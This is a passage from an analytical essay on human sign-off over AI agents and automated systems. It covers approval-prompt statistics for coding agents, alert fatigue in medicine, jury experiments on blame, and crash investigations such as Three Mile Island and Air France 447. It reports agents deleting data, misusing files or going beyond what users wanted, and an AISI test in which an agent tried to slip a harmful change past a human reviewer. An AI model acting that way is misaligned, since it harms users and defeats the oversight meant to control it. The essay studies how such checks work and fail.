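Most of these objections came after the agent had finished. Users interrupted it in only 4.5% of turns. A late objection can fix bad code but can't bring back a deleted database, and, as CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) points out, the finished code doesn't show every command the agent ran. Frequent objections didn't keep the code safe either. Code written more than 99% by agents had 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line as code written entirely by people, although the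 projects may have differed in other ways. The programmers were also early adopters who knew that others could read their logs, and a language model decided which of their messages counted as objections.

### Commands that run without a prompt

Approval rates leave out every command that runs without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run unprompted. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command. Another 43% allow any use of Python or a similar language, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The equivalent figure for Kiro was 13.4%.

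If an approval gate catches three in four dangerous commands in sessions that use it, but a quarter of sessions have no prompts and are otherwise similar, it catches only about 56% of dangerous commands overall. A deployer that tests the gate only in sessions that use it will overestimate its protection.

People also approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the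 start, and watching helps only if they can intervene before the damage is done.

Turning off prompts can be reasonable when an agent is confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, because the agent can do little harm there. The paper on agent-human interaction cites an Anthropic figure that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cuts prompts by 84%. The usage figures do not separate people who took this precaution from people who turned prompts off because they were tired of approving them.

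Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files (28%), the user had let the agent act without asking. About a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. If the same were true of the products in the reports, sessions without prompts would be only slightly overrepresented. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover several products and people may turn off prompts mainly when little is at stake. Still, it provides no evidence that prompts prevent most accidents.

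### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm under manual approval with harm under its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the automated check.

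These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. They may not even show which method is safer. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automated ones, the percentages above would mean about six harmful sessions under manual approval and seven under the automated check. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind were flagged. Users also chose their own settings, and those who chose the automated check may have been doing different work.

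Some of the sessions classed as "manual approval" were also only partly manual. Under that setting, a user's broad rules still let commands run without anyone seeing them, while the automated check sets such rules aside. Some of the harm may therefore have come from commands that no person reviewed. The comparison is better evidence against manual approval as people configure it than against careful reading.

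Anthropic itself makes this distinction, saying that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In Anthropic's tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In these misses, the check usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

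Users are the best judges of what they meant, which is another reason to have them review the few commands the check blocks. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, rather than the 1% assumed in the earlier example. At that rate, if four in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, nearly half of the blocked commands would be dangerous, instead of a quarter.

### Alerts that doctors override

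Doctors have faced a similar problem for decades. When they prescribe a drug, hospital software may warn them of an allergy or a harmful interaction, and they can override the warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Medical researchers can check patient records to judge whether a doctor's override of an alert was reasonable. Karen Nanji and colleagues did this in 2014 for a sample drawn from more than 157,000 outpatient alerts. Doctors overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function and 77% of allergy alerts, so the two look the same in a usage log. But the researchers judged 92% of allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 12% of kidney overrides. If the sample is representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about 69% of all kidney alerts and 6% of allergy alerts.

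A company could audit a random sample of approved agent commands in the same way. The audit would take none of the reviewers' time, unlike planting dangerous commands for them to find. But if four commands in 1,000 are dangerous, the auditor would have to read about 1,000 approvals to find a few mistakes.

In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder in a patient's visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept one, and repeated reminders for the same patient also reduced acceptance. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which they should have if clinicians were simply getting used to alerts. On this evidence, cutting the number of prompts per task would help reviewers more than a lighter schedule, though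 approving a command differs from treating a patient.

### Doctors who sign for insurers

A hasty override in a hospital harms the patient and may embarrass the hospital, but an insurer can profit from a doctor's haste. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm picked out claims where the diagnosis did not match the company's list of acceptable reasons for a test, and a doctor then signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment.

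Doctors need 100 hours to sign 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each, and would need 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The insurer saves that time as well as the money it doesn't pay out, while the patient gets the bill and has to appeal. Better prompts would help little, because the insurer has no reason to want slower doctors. A doctor's signature is still valuable to the insurer because it makes an automated refusal look like a medical judgment.

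Cigna's members sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their class action proceed. The members argue that their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing a batch of refusals does not count as a decision. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota let contract claims proceed against UnitedHealth, another insurer, over an algorithm that predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital. Neither judge decided whether the insurer had done anything wrong.

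California and Arizona have passed laws governing the sign-off. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a qualified health professional, not an AI tool alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Under a law Arizona passed in 2025, a medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, use independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. These laws make it harder to defend signing in batches, but neither sets a minimum time for a review. A regulator checking whether a doctor exercised judgment still needs timing records like those ProPublica obtained.

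### Amazon's sign-off rule and its critics

Employers also require sign-off after something goes wrong. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped shoppers from checking out for about six hours. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cited an internal email obtained by the Financial Times.

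Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes both the reported rule and the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's account of another internal document, in which the executive Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon may have considered a sign-off rule and dropped it, or the email may have meant something narrower. In February, according to GeekWire, Amazon's cloud division had already publicly rebutted a Financial Times story that its AI tools had caused at least two outages.

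A rule like the one reported could easily overwhelm the people who approve changes. If a senior engineer supervises six juniors who each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the senior engineer would spend seven and a half hours a day on reviews. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, though the reports do not include how many of those people reviewed code.

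It is also unclear whether a second signature would have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to AI. An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer would have caught the mistake only if they knew the wiki was wrong. Amazon called this a user error but said its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It updated its internal guidance. Limiting how far one engineer's mistake can spread would protect the site even when a reviewer misses the mistake.

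In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, criticised human approval more generally. According to The Next Web (2026), he said that people who must repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who jump at every alarm on their first day but ignore alarms after weeks of false ones. Anthropic's testers fit this pattern, since they caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. But clinicians' response to new reminders did not decline in Ancker's study, which fits the pattern less well. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon also has a commercial interest in the argument, because customers who must approve every action will run fewer agents on its cloud.

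Brandwine would replace step-by-step approval with "accountability end to end". Amazon's logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named person, and whoever deployed the agent is responsible for an outage it causes, even if nobody approved the command. This ties responsibility to an earlier decision, when a person chooses the agent's task and perhaps its permissions, and usually has more control than when a prompt appears. But the person in Brandwine's example is an individual employee. If a company presses an employee to use an agent whose design or limits they cannot change, the employee could still be blamed for something they didn't control. IBM has raised a similar worry, warning that human approval can amount to "liability laundering".

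Approval can work, even against an agent that is trying to get around it. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project, and a human reviewer refused it. However, AISI's *Incident Report* says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The reviewer was judging an unexpected change from a stranger, which is more suspicious than the hundredth routine command from one's own assistant.

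### The burden on the people who review

Approval takes people's time even when it works. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so its interruptions can affect half the working week. Kiro prompted users for permission about once every six actions.

Anthropic's own staff have the same problem. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study the company published in October. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour those employees worked. Interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their week. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

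An idle agent costs little by itself, and some of the waiting was presumably for new instructions, not approvals. Still, the figure helps explain why a company would want to remove the prompts. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check submit about 25% more code changes. Removing prompts also lets agents run unattended for longer, which may increase risk.

The interruptions may also make people worse at reviewing. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled, and their time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%. The analysis did not measure approvals separately, but reviewing a complicated change takes uninterrupted concentration.

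Some workers suffer psychological harm. Content moderators remove violent and sexual material from social networks, and data labellers mark similar material so that AI systems can learn to recognise it. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned about $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for a filter to make ChatGPT safer. Workers told the magazine the job had left them mentally scarred. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, ended its contract with OpenAI early.

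In 2020, Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports diagnosing the disorder in more than 140 of them. Those diagnosed were suing and had volunteered for assessment, so the number can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators, but it does show that many people were seriously ill after doing this work.

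Counts of a product's accidents don't include harm to the people who read disturbing text to build its filter. If those people work for a contractor in another country, a filter that spares millions of users from such text looks like a pure gain. When the contractor also pays for their treatment, the company that orders the work has little financial reason to reduce their exposure, for example by blurring images or limiting hours.

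Low pay can also make the safeguard worse. Fortune (2023) describes a labelling job that came with 43 pages of instructions, including one to label leggings but not tights, while workers in Kenya earned as little as a dollar an hour. Many contractors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, had started using AI to do their labelling. The buyer sees the finished label but not who or what chose it, so careful work earns nothing extra.

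## Experiments and surveys on who is blamed

Elish based the concept of the moral crumple zone on a few famous accidents, which nobody can rerun with a different division of control. Experimenters can instead vary who or what was in control in a *vignette*, a short invented story about an accident, and ask a separate group of people about each version how much each party is to blame. Most of these studies find that people judge a machine more leniently when a person was supposed to be watching it, but the effect ranges from large to barely noticeable.

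### A driver and a car that both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) described a car with two drivers, each of which could be a person or a machine. The first drives, and the second watches and steps in if the first makes an error. In the main story, the first driver heads towards a pedestrian, the second fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers pooled the two ratings.

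An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), lists the averages for the first study, which had 786 American participants:

| First driver | Second driver | Blame for the first | Blame for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |

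A person supervising a machine got 73, about the same as a person supervising another person. Participants therefore didn't blame people more for having a machine as a partner, although they did blame the machine less when its partner was human. This differs slightly from Elish's account, in which the person absorbs the machine's share of the blame, but the machine's maker benefits in both cases.

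The second study added a fully automated car with nobody supervising it. When that car failed to swerve, participants rated the blame on the car or its manufacturer at 76, compared with 60 when a person was supervising. They rated the blame on the person in the car at 33 for a passenger and 70 for a supervisor.

Awad and Levine then rewrote the story as a realistic news article. A group of 375 people recruited online blamed the person 11 points more than the machine, compared with 17 points in each of the first two studies. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read the same kind of article, the gap was only 2.6 points, though most demographic groups still blamed the person more. The representative sample is the best guide to what the public thinks, and it suggests that people blame the two almost equally.

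### Taking over from a machine

In those stories, nothing prevented the human driver from swerving. Real automation may hand over control just as things go wrong, after a long period in which the person had nothing to do. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* tested how people judge such handovers. Thirty jury-eligible Americans read 16 accident reports in which an AI told the driver to take over and the car later crashed. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long the driver had been in control.

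On a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), the average answer was 12.5. When Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers for a new group, the average was again 12.5. For another new group, Avery replaced it with the company that created the AI, and the average was 15.4. Asking about legal liability or cause instead of fault made no significant difference.

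The right answer is not necessarily 50, so these figures are less damning than they look. In some reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, and blaming the driver then seems fair. Avery's better evidence is that the average stayed below 28 for every report that named the AI, even when the crash came soon after the handover. But the car experiment had no version in which one person handed over to another, so it can't show how much of the blame was due to a machine being involved.

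Avery's second experiment did compare an AI adviser with a human one. In it, 130 people read about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Auditors later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that the judge had followed an AI's recommendation, and half read that the recommendation came from a human expert. On a scale where 0 meant the judge was entirely at fault, the averages were 38 with the AI and 47 with the expert. The judge therefore received nine points more blame when the adviser was a machine, a difference that is statistically significant but much smaller than the car experiment might suggest.

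Avery attributes the difference to people seeing machines as incapable of moral wrongdoing and so looking for the nearest person who is capable of it. Participants did assign more fault to those they rated as more morally capable, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause. Ignorance may also contribute. In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read that research shows handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. They averaged 49, and the rest averaged 38. The explanation was blunt about handovers setting people up to fail, so some participants may have just given the answer they thought was expected.

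### Blame for a crash the driver could hardly prevent

People might blame a supervisor because they overestimate what a supervisor can do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested this by asking participants about the driver's ability as well as responsibility. The study recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. In every version of the scenario, the car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and signalled the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed.

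The driver had been paying full attention, had chosen to use the car's entertainment system, or had let their mind wander. Participants recognised that distraction made a driver less aware of the road and less able to take over. But those who thought the driver was less able to take over did not hold the driver less responsible, or hold the car and its manufacturer more responsible. In the statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility was about 56 points below the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the car's about 65 points below.

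It is reasonable to blame a driver who reads the news for several minutes before a crash, because they caused their own inability to respond, just as a drunk driver causes their own slow reactions. Blaming a driver whose mind wanders is harder to defend, because monotony makes attention drift without the driver deciding to stop watching. Participants blamed that driver about as much as the one who chose to look away. Many reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise by buying or using the car, and some pointed to the manual. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, blamed the driver less.

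Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants that the crash was unavoidable, so participants may have thought that even a distracted driver had some chance of avoiding it. About 80% of those recruited had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car, and they may judge differently after trying to supervise one for an hour.

### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

A radiologist who misses a tumour has usually had time to look at the scan, unlike someone who faces a sudden handover. In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 50.0% of participants found the radiologist liable when an AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had detected it.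 For cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

The higher figures could reflect a reasonable judgment rather than prejudice. If the AI also misses the bleed, that suggests the bleed was hard to see, while a radiologist who dismisses a correct alert has ignored a warning. But the warning is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms. When participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for missing the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

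Hindsight probably makes jurors blame the radiologist more. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. The AI flags the abnormality in advance, and the jury can see the record of the alert. Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI found could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without AI.

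In a follow-up published in 2026, nearly three quarters of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, this fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so jurors seem to reward visible effort even when it doesn't help the patient. This could encourage useful care, since a second reading sometimes catches an error, but also steps taken mainly to look good in the record. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

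People judge treatment decisions similarly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American experiments as suggesting that jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's advice, whereas legal scholars had worried that following unusual advice would increase liability.

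### What overseers think of their own part

*Don't blame me* surveyed the overseers themselves, whereas the studies above all surveyed outsiders. Its 274 participants watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each, they had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. Every action in the last situation led to a crash, so all participants had experienced at least one failure before they rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's on seven-point scales.

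Participants with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and also felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less about it. Among participants with more than one action, the number of actions made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between groups, so participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible.

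The group with one action was in much the same position as an engineer at an approval gate. Participants could always refuse, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions across all groups. The one-action group made the best decisions in the first nine situations, because the AI always left the correct action available. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve decisions. Limiting participants to one action was therefore the only restriction that made the drone safer, and it also made them feel less responsible.

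Together with the driving study by Beckers and colleagues, this suggests that an operator who can only approve or refuse may feel little responsibility for an outcome, while outsiders blame that operator as they would someone in full control. But no study here measured both judgements in the same case.

### When people blame the machine or the managers

People readily blame a machine when it alone makes the mistake. Awad and Levine included a second story in which the first driver correctly keeps the car on course and the second swerves into a pedestrian. When the second driver was a machine overriding a person, participants gave the machine a blame rating of 84 and the person 19. When a person overrode a machine, the person got 87 and the machine 16. A general prejudice against people would not produce this pattern. Participants seem to have blamed whichever driver made the mistake and cared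 little whether it was a person or a machine.

The fully automated car is another counterexample, since its rating of 76 was about the same as that of a human driver who failed to swerve an ordinary car. Participants blamed the machine less than the person only when both had failed. But both do fail when a dangerous command gets through an approval gate, because the agent has proposed it and the engineer has approved it.

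Workers in one survey mostly blamed people higher up for a mistake in a written safety procedure. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that TRADESAFE, which sells safety equipment, surveyed 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing and similar jobs. Each read one of three randomly assigned versions of the story, in which a person had written the procedure, an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or an AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

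When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 56% of respondents blamed company leaders or the safety department, and 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. This is clear evidence that people don't always blame whoever is closest to the accident. But the employee had no duty to check the procedure, so the employee is only loosely comparable to a supervising driver. Workers may also blame management more readily than jurors would.

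Results from the other two versions fit the crumple zone idea better. The share blaming leaders or the safety department was 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. If the three groups were similar in size, the drop from 56% to 39% is unlikely to be due to chance. The review reduced the blame on management even though the reviewer had missed the mistake.

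Managers may also believe that reviews are happening when they aren't. In a survey, 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, compared with 23% of safety professionals. Only 18% of workers said their employer had a formal policy on who was accountable for errors in these documents.

### From a questionnaire to a verdict

Mock jurors spend a few minutes reading a summary in which the facts are settled, whereas jurors at a trial hear lawyers dispute the facts, the judge explain the law, and experts explain what the operator could have seen. The experiments on handovers and false alarms suggest that explanations like the experts' can change people's minds considerably. Press coverage may have the opposite effect. After the first fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, in 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators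 found no evidence of this.

Suppose a verdict against a radiologist needs at least nine of twelve jurors, and each votes independently at the rates in Bernstein's study. If each juror has a 50% chance of voting against the radiologist, about 7% of juries reach that verdict. If the chance is 72.9%, about 58% do. A difference of 23 percentage points between individual jurors becomes one of about 51 points between juries. Real jurors influence each other, however, and Avery notes that research is inconsistent on whether discussion corrects individual judgements or makes them more extreme.

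Vignettes are good evidence of people's first reactions but a poor basis for predicting how often operators will lose in court, because many disputes never reach a jury. The parties may settle, or the country may not use juries for such cases. Tacconelli and colleagues ran their trial to find out whether following an AI's advice also protects physicians where court-appointed experts decide liability. Vignettes are also weak evidence about blame inside a company, where a manager with a reputation to protect may decide who loses their job.

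### What expected blame rewards

If people blame a company less when a human supervisor also failed, the company has a reason to add a supervisor even if that person prevents few accidents. In the earlier example, a company that bears the whole loss from accidents saves $40,000 a year by buying a test environment that costs $20,000.

Suppose, very roughly, that losses follow the ratings in Awad and Levine's second study. If the company's loss falls in proportion to its own rating, from 76 to 60, a test environment still saves the company about $31,500 a year, and the company should buy one. If a court instead divides the loss in proportion to both parties' ratings, the company's share falls from 70% without a supervisor to 46% with one. The test environment's savings then fall from about $27,900 to $18,300, and the lower figure is less than the test environment costs.

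Nobody has shown that losses follow blame ratings, and the tiny gap in the representative sample suggests a weaker effect. A supervisor who catches errors also makes the system safer. But none of these studies told participants how often the supervisor or reviewer caught errors, so a reviewer who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands might protect a company's reputation just as well as one who stops 89%. If so, a company that cares mainly about blame has little reason to pay for the better reviewer.

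Operators often have an incentive to defer to the machine. In Awad and Levine's first study, participants gave a human supervisor a blame rating of 87 for wrongly overriding the machine and 73 for wrongly leaving it alone. A supervisor who wanted only to minimise blame, and expected none for a correct decision, would override the machine only when at least 54% sure that it was wrong, which is a slight bias towards doing nothing. Makers of emergency systems have a stronger incentive not to act. Their machine's blame rating is 84 for a wrongful override and 53 for failing to act, so on the same reasoning it should step in only when the driver is at least 61% likely to be wrong.

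Radiologists probably have more reason to defer when an AI raises an alarm. Accepting a false alarm usually means another scan or a biopsy, which costs the patient money and causes worry but is less likely to end in a lawsuit than a missed cancer. Baird told Radiology Business that existing biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". The same pressure could be useful for an engineer who reviews only the commands that an automated check has stopped, since the main danger there is overruling a correct alarm. The pressure is harmful when the machine recommends going ahead and the operator has good reason to refuse.

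These incentives matter only if operators expect blame, and many do. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility if an AI caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. None of the experiments above measured whether fear of blame makes operators defer, though Awad and Levine mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores to reduce their responsibility for releasing defendants.

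Telling jurors the AI's error rate would reduce the pressure on radiologists, since doing so removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI in Bernstein's study. But the manufacturer and the hospital can usually measure that rate best, and both may be reluctant to publish figures showing that half of the alarms are false.

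## Accident investigations that compare control with blame

In a vignette, the researcher decides how much control the driver had. After a real accident, investigators have to use recordings, instruments and wreckage to work out what the operator could have done. They usually leave others to decide who was to blame and who pays. The BEA, which investigates French air accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), its American counterpart, both state that they don't apportion blame, and American law keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages.

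### Three Mile Island

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as designed. But the valve then stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water drained out through it. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators thought the system had too much water and overrode the pumps. As Elish recounts, over a third of the uranium in the core melted.

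The control room instruments misled the operators about whether the valve had closed and how much water the reactor held. A light showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. No instrument measured the water around the core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which stayed full while the reactor emptied. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

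The operators did miss some evidence. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, which suggested a leak, but the valve had leaked for some time and they had become used to high readings. Someone had also left valves in the backup water supply closed after a test two days earlier. Elish writes that no indicator in the control room showed this. According to the presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny, two lights did show it, although a maintenance tag covered one of them, and it took an operator eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed. The operators therefore had more information than Elish suggests, though it still didn't make the situation clear.

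Elish quotes the Kemeny commission's view that the Three Mile Island accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". But the commission also found failures among the plant's managers, the reactor's manufacturer and the regulator. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the manufacturer then warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. When two crews at different plants make the same mistake, their training and instruments are a more likely explanation than individual carelessness.

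Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press story that May mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The legal penalties, however, fell on the plant's owner. The regulator fined the company, which also pleaded guilty in 1984 to a charge over inaccurate leak tests before the accident. Prosecutors did not charge any operator with causing the meltdown.

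### Why people take over badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people often fail when they have to take over from a machine. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate and ask them to monitor the machine.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when they have to take over. Someone who takes over suddenly also has to work out what the process has been doing for the last few minutes, which they would already know if they had been controlling it by hand. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive before their shift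 to get a feel for the process.

Operators usually take over from the machine when something has gone wrong, which is when the task requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also noted that if a company uses a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than a person, the person can't check those decisions properly as they happen, a problem that applies directly to approval gates.

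### Air France 447

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The computers of an Airbus A330 normally override any command that would cause a stall. Elish quotes a 1986 newspaper article's promise that a related model would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". But the override depends on reliable airspeed readings.

On 1 June 2009, an A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes earlier. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the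 autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The plane hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, and a voice repeatedly announced "stall". But at very steep angles the computers treated their readings as invalid and stopped the warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, as if the correction had caused the problem. The two control sticks moved independently, so neither copilot could feel what the other was doing.

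The crew could still have saved the aircraft by lowering the nose and keeping it down to end the stall. Most of the events in BEA's summary of the causes are things the crew did wrong or failed to do. But BEA also found that the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. This differs slightly from the erosion of skill that Bainbridge described, because the copilots had never been taught these skills. Erosion may have contributed too, since both copilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses.

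The courts took 17 years to reach a conviction. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris's chronology (2026), investigating judges dismissed the manslaughter case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. The appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026.

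The Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France. Airbus hadn't provided a cockpit message explaining the failure in its first seconds, or introduced its stall-recovery procedure in time. It also underestimated the danger of Pitot failures and was slow to inform airlines about them. Air France hadn't trained its pilots adequately or acted properly on crews' reports of repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' faults alone had caused the crash.

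Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That is hard to reconcile with BEA's account of the pilots' errors, and even with the court's own list of faults, which describes each as an indirect but certain contribution. The pilots had died and were not on trial, but the head of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" them. SNPL, the French pilots' union and a civil party in the case, argued in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that it was unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible.

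The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. This is only a few minutes' revenue for either one, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), although families said the companies' reputations were at stake. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Four sets of judges have split evenly on much the same evidence, so how far the companies' negligence caused the crash is still in dispute.

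### Boeing 737 MAX

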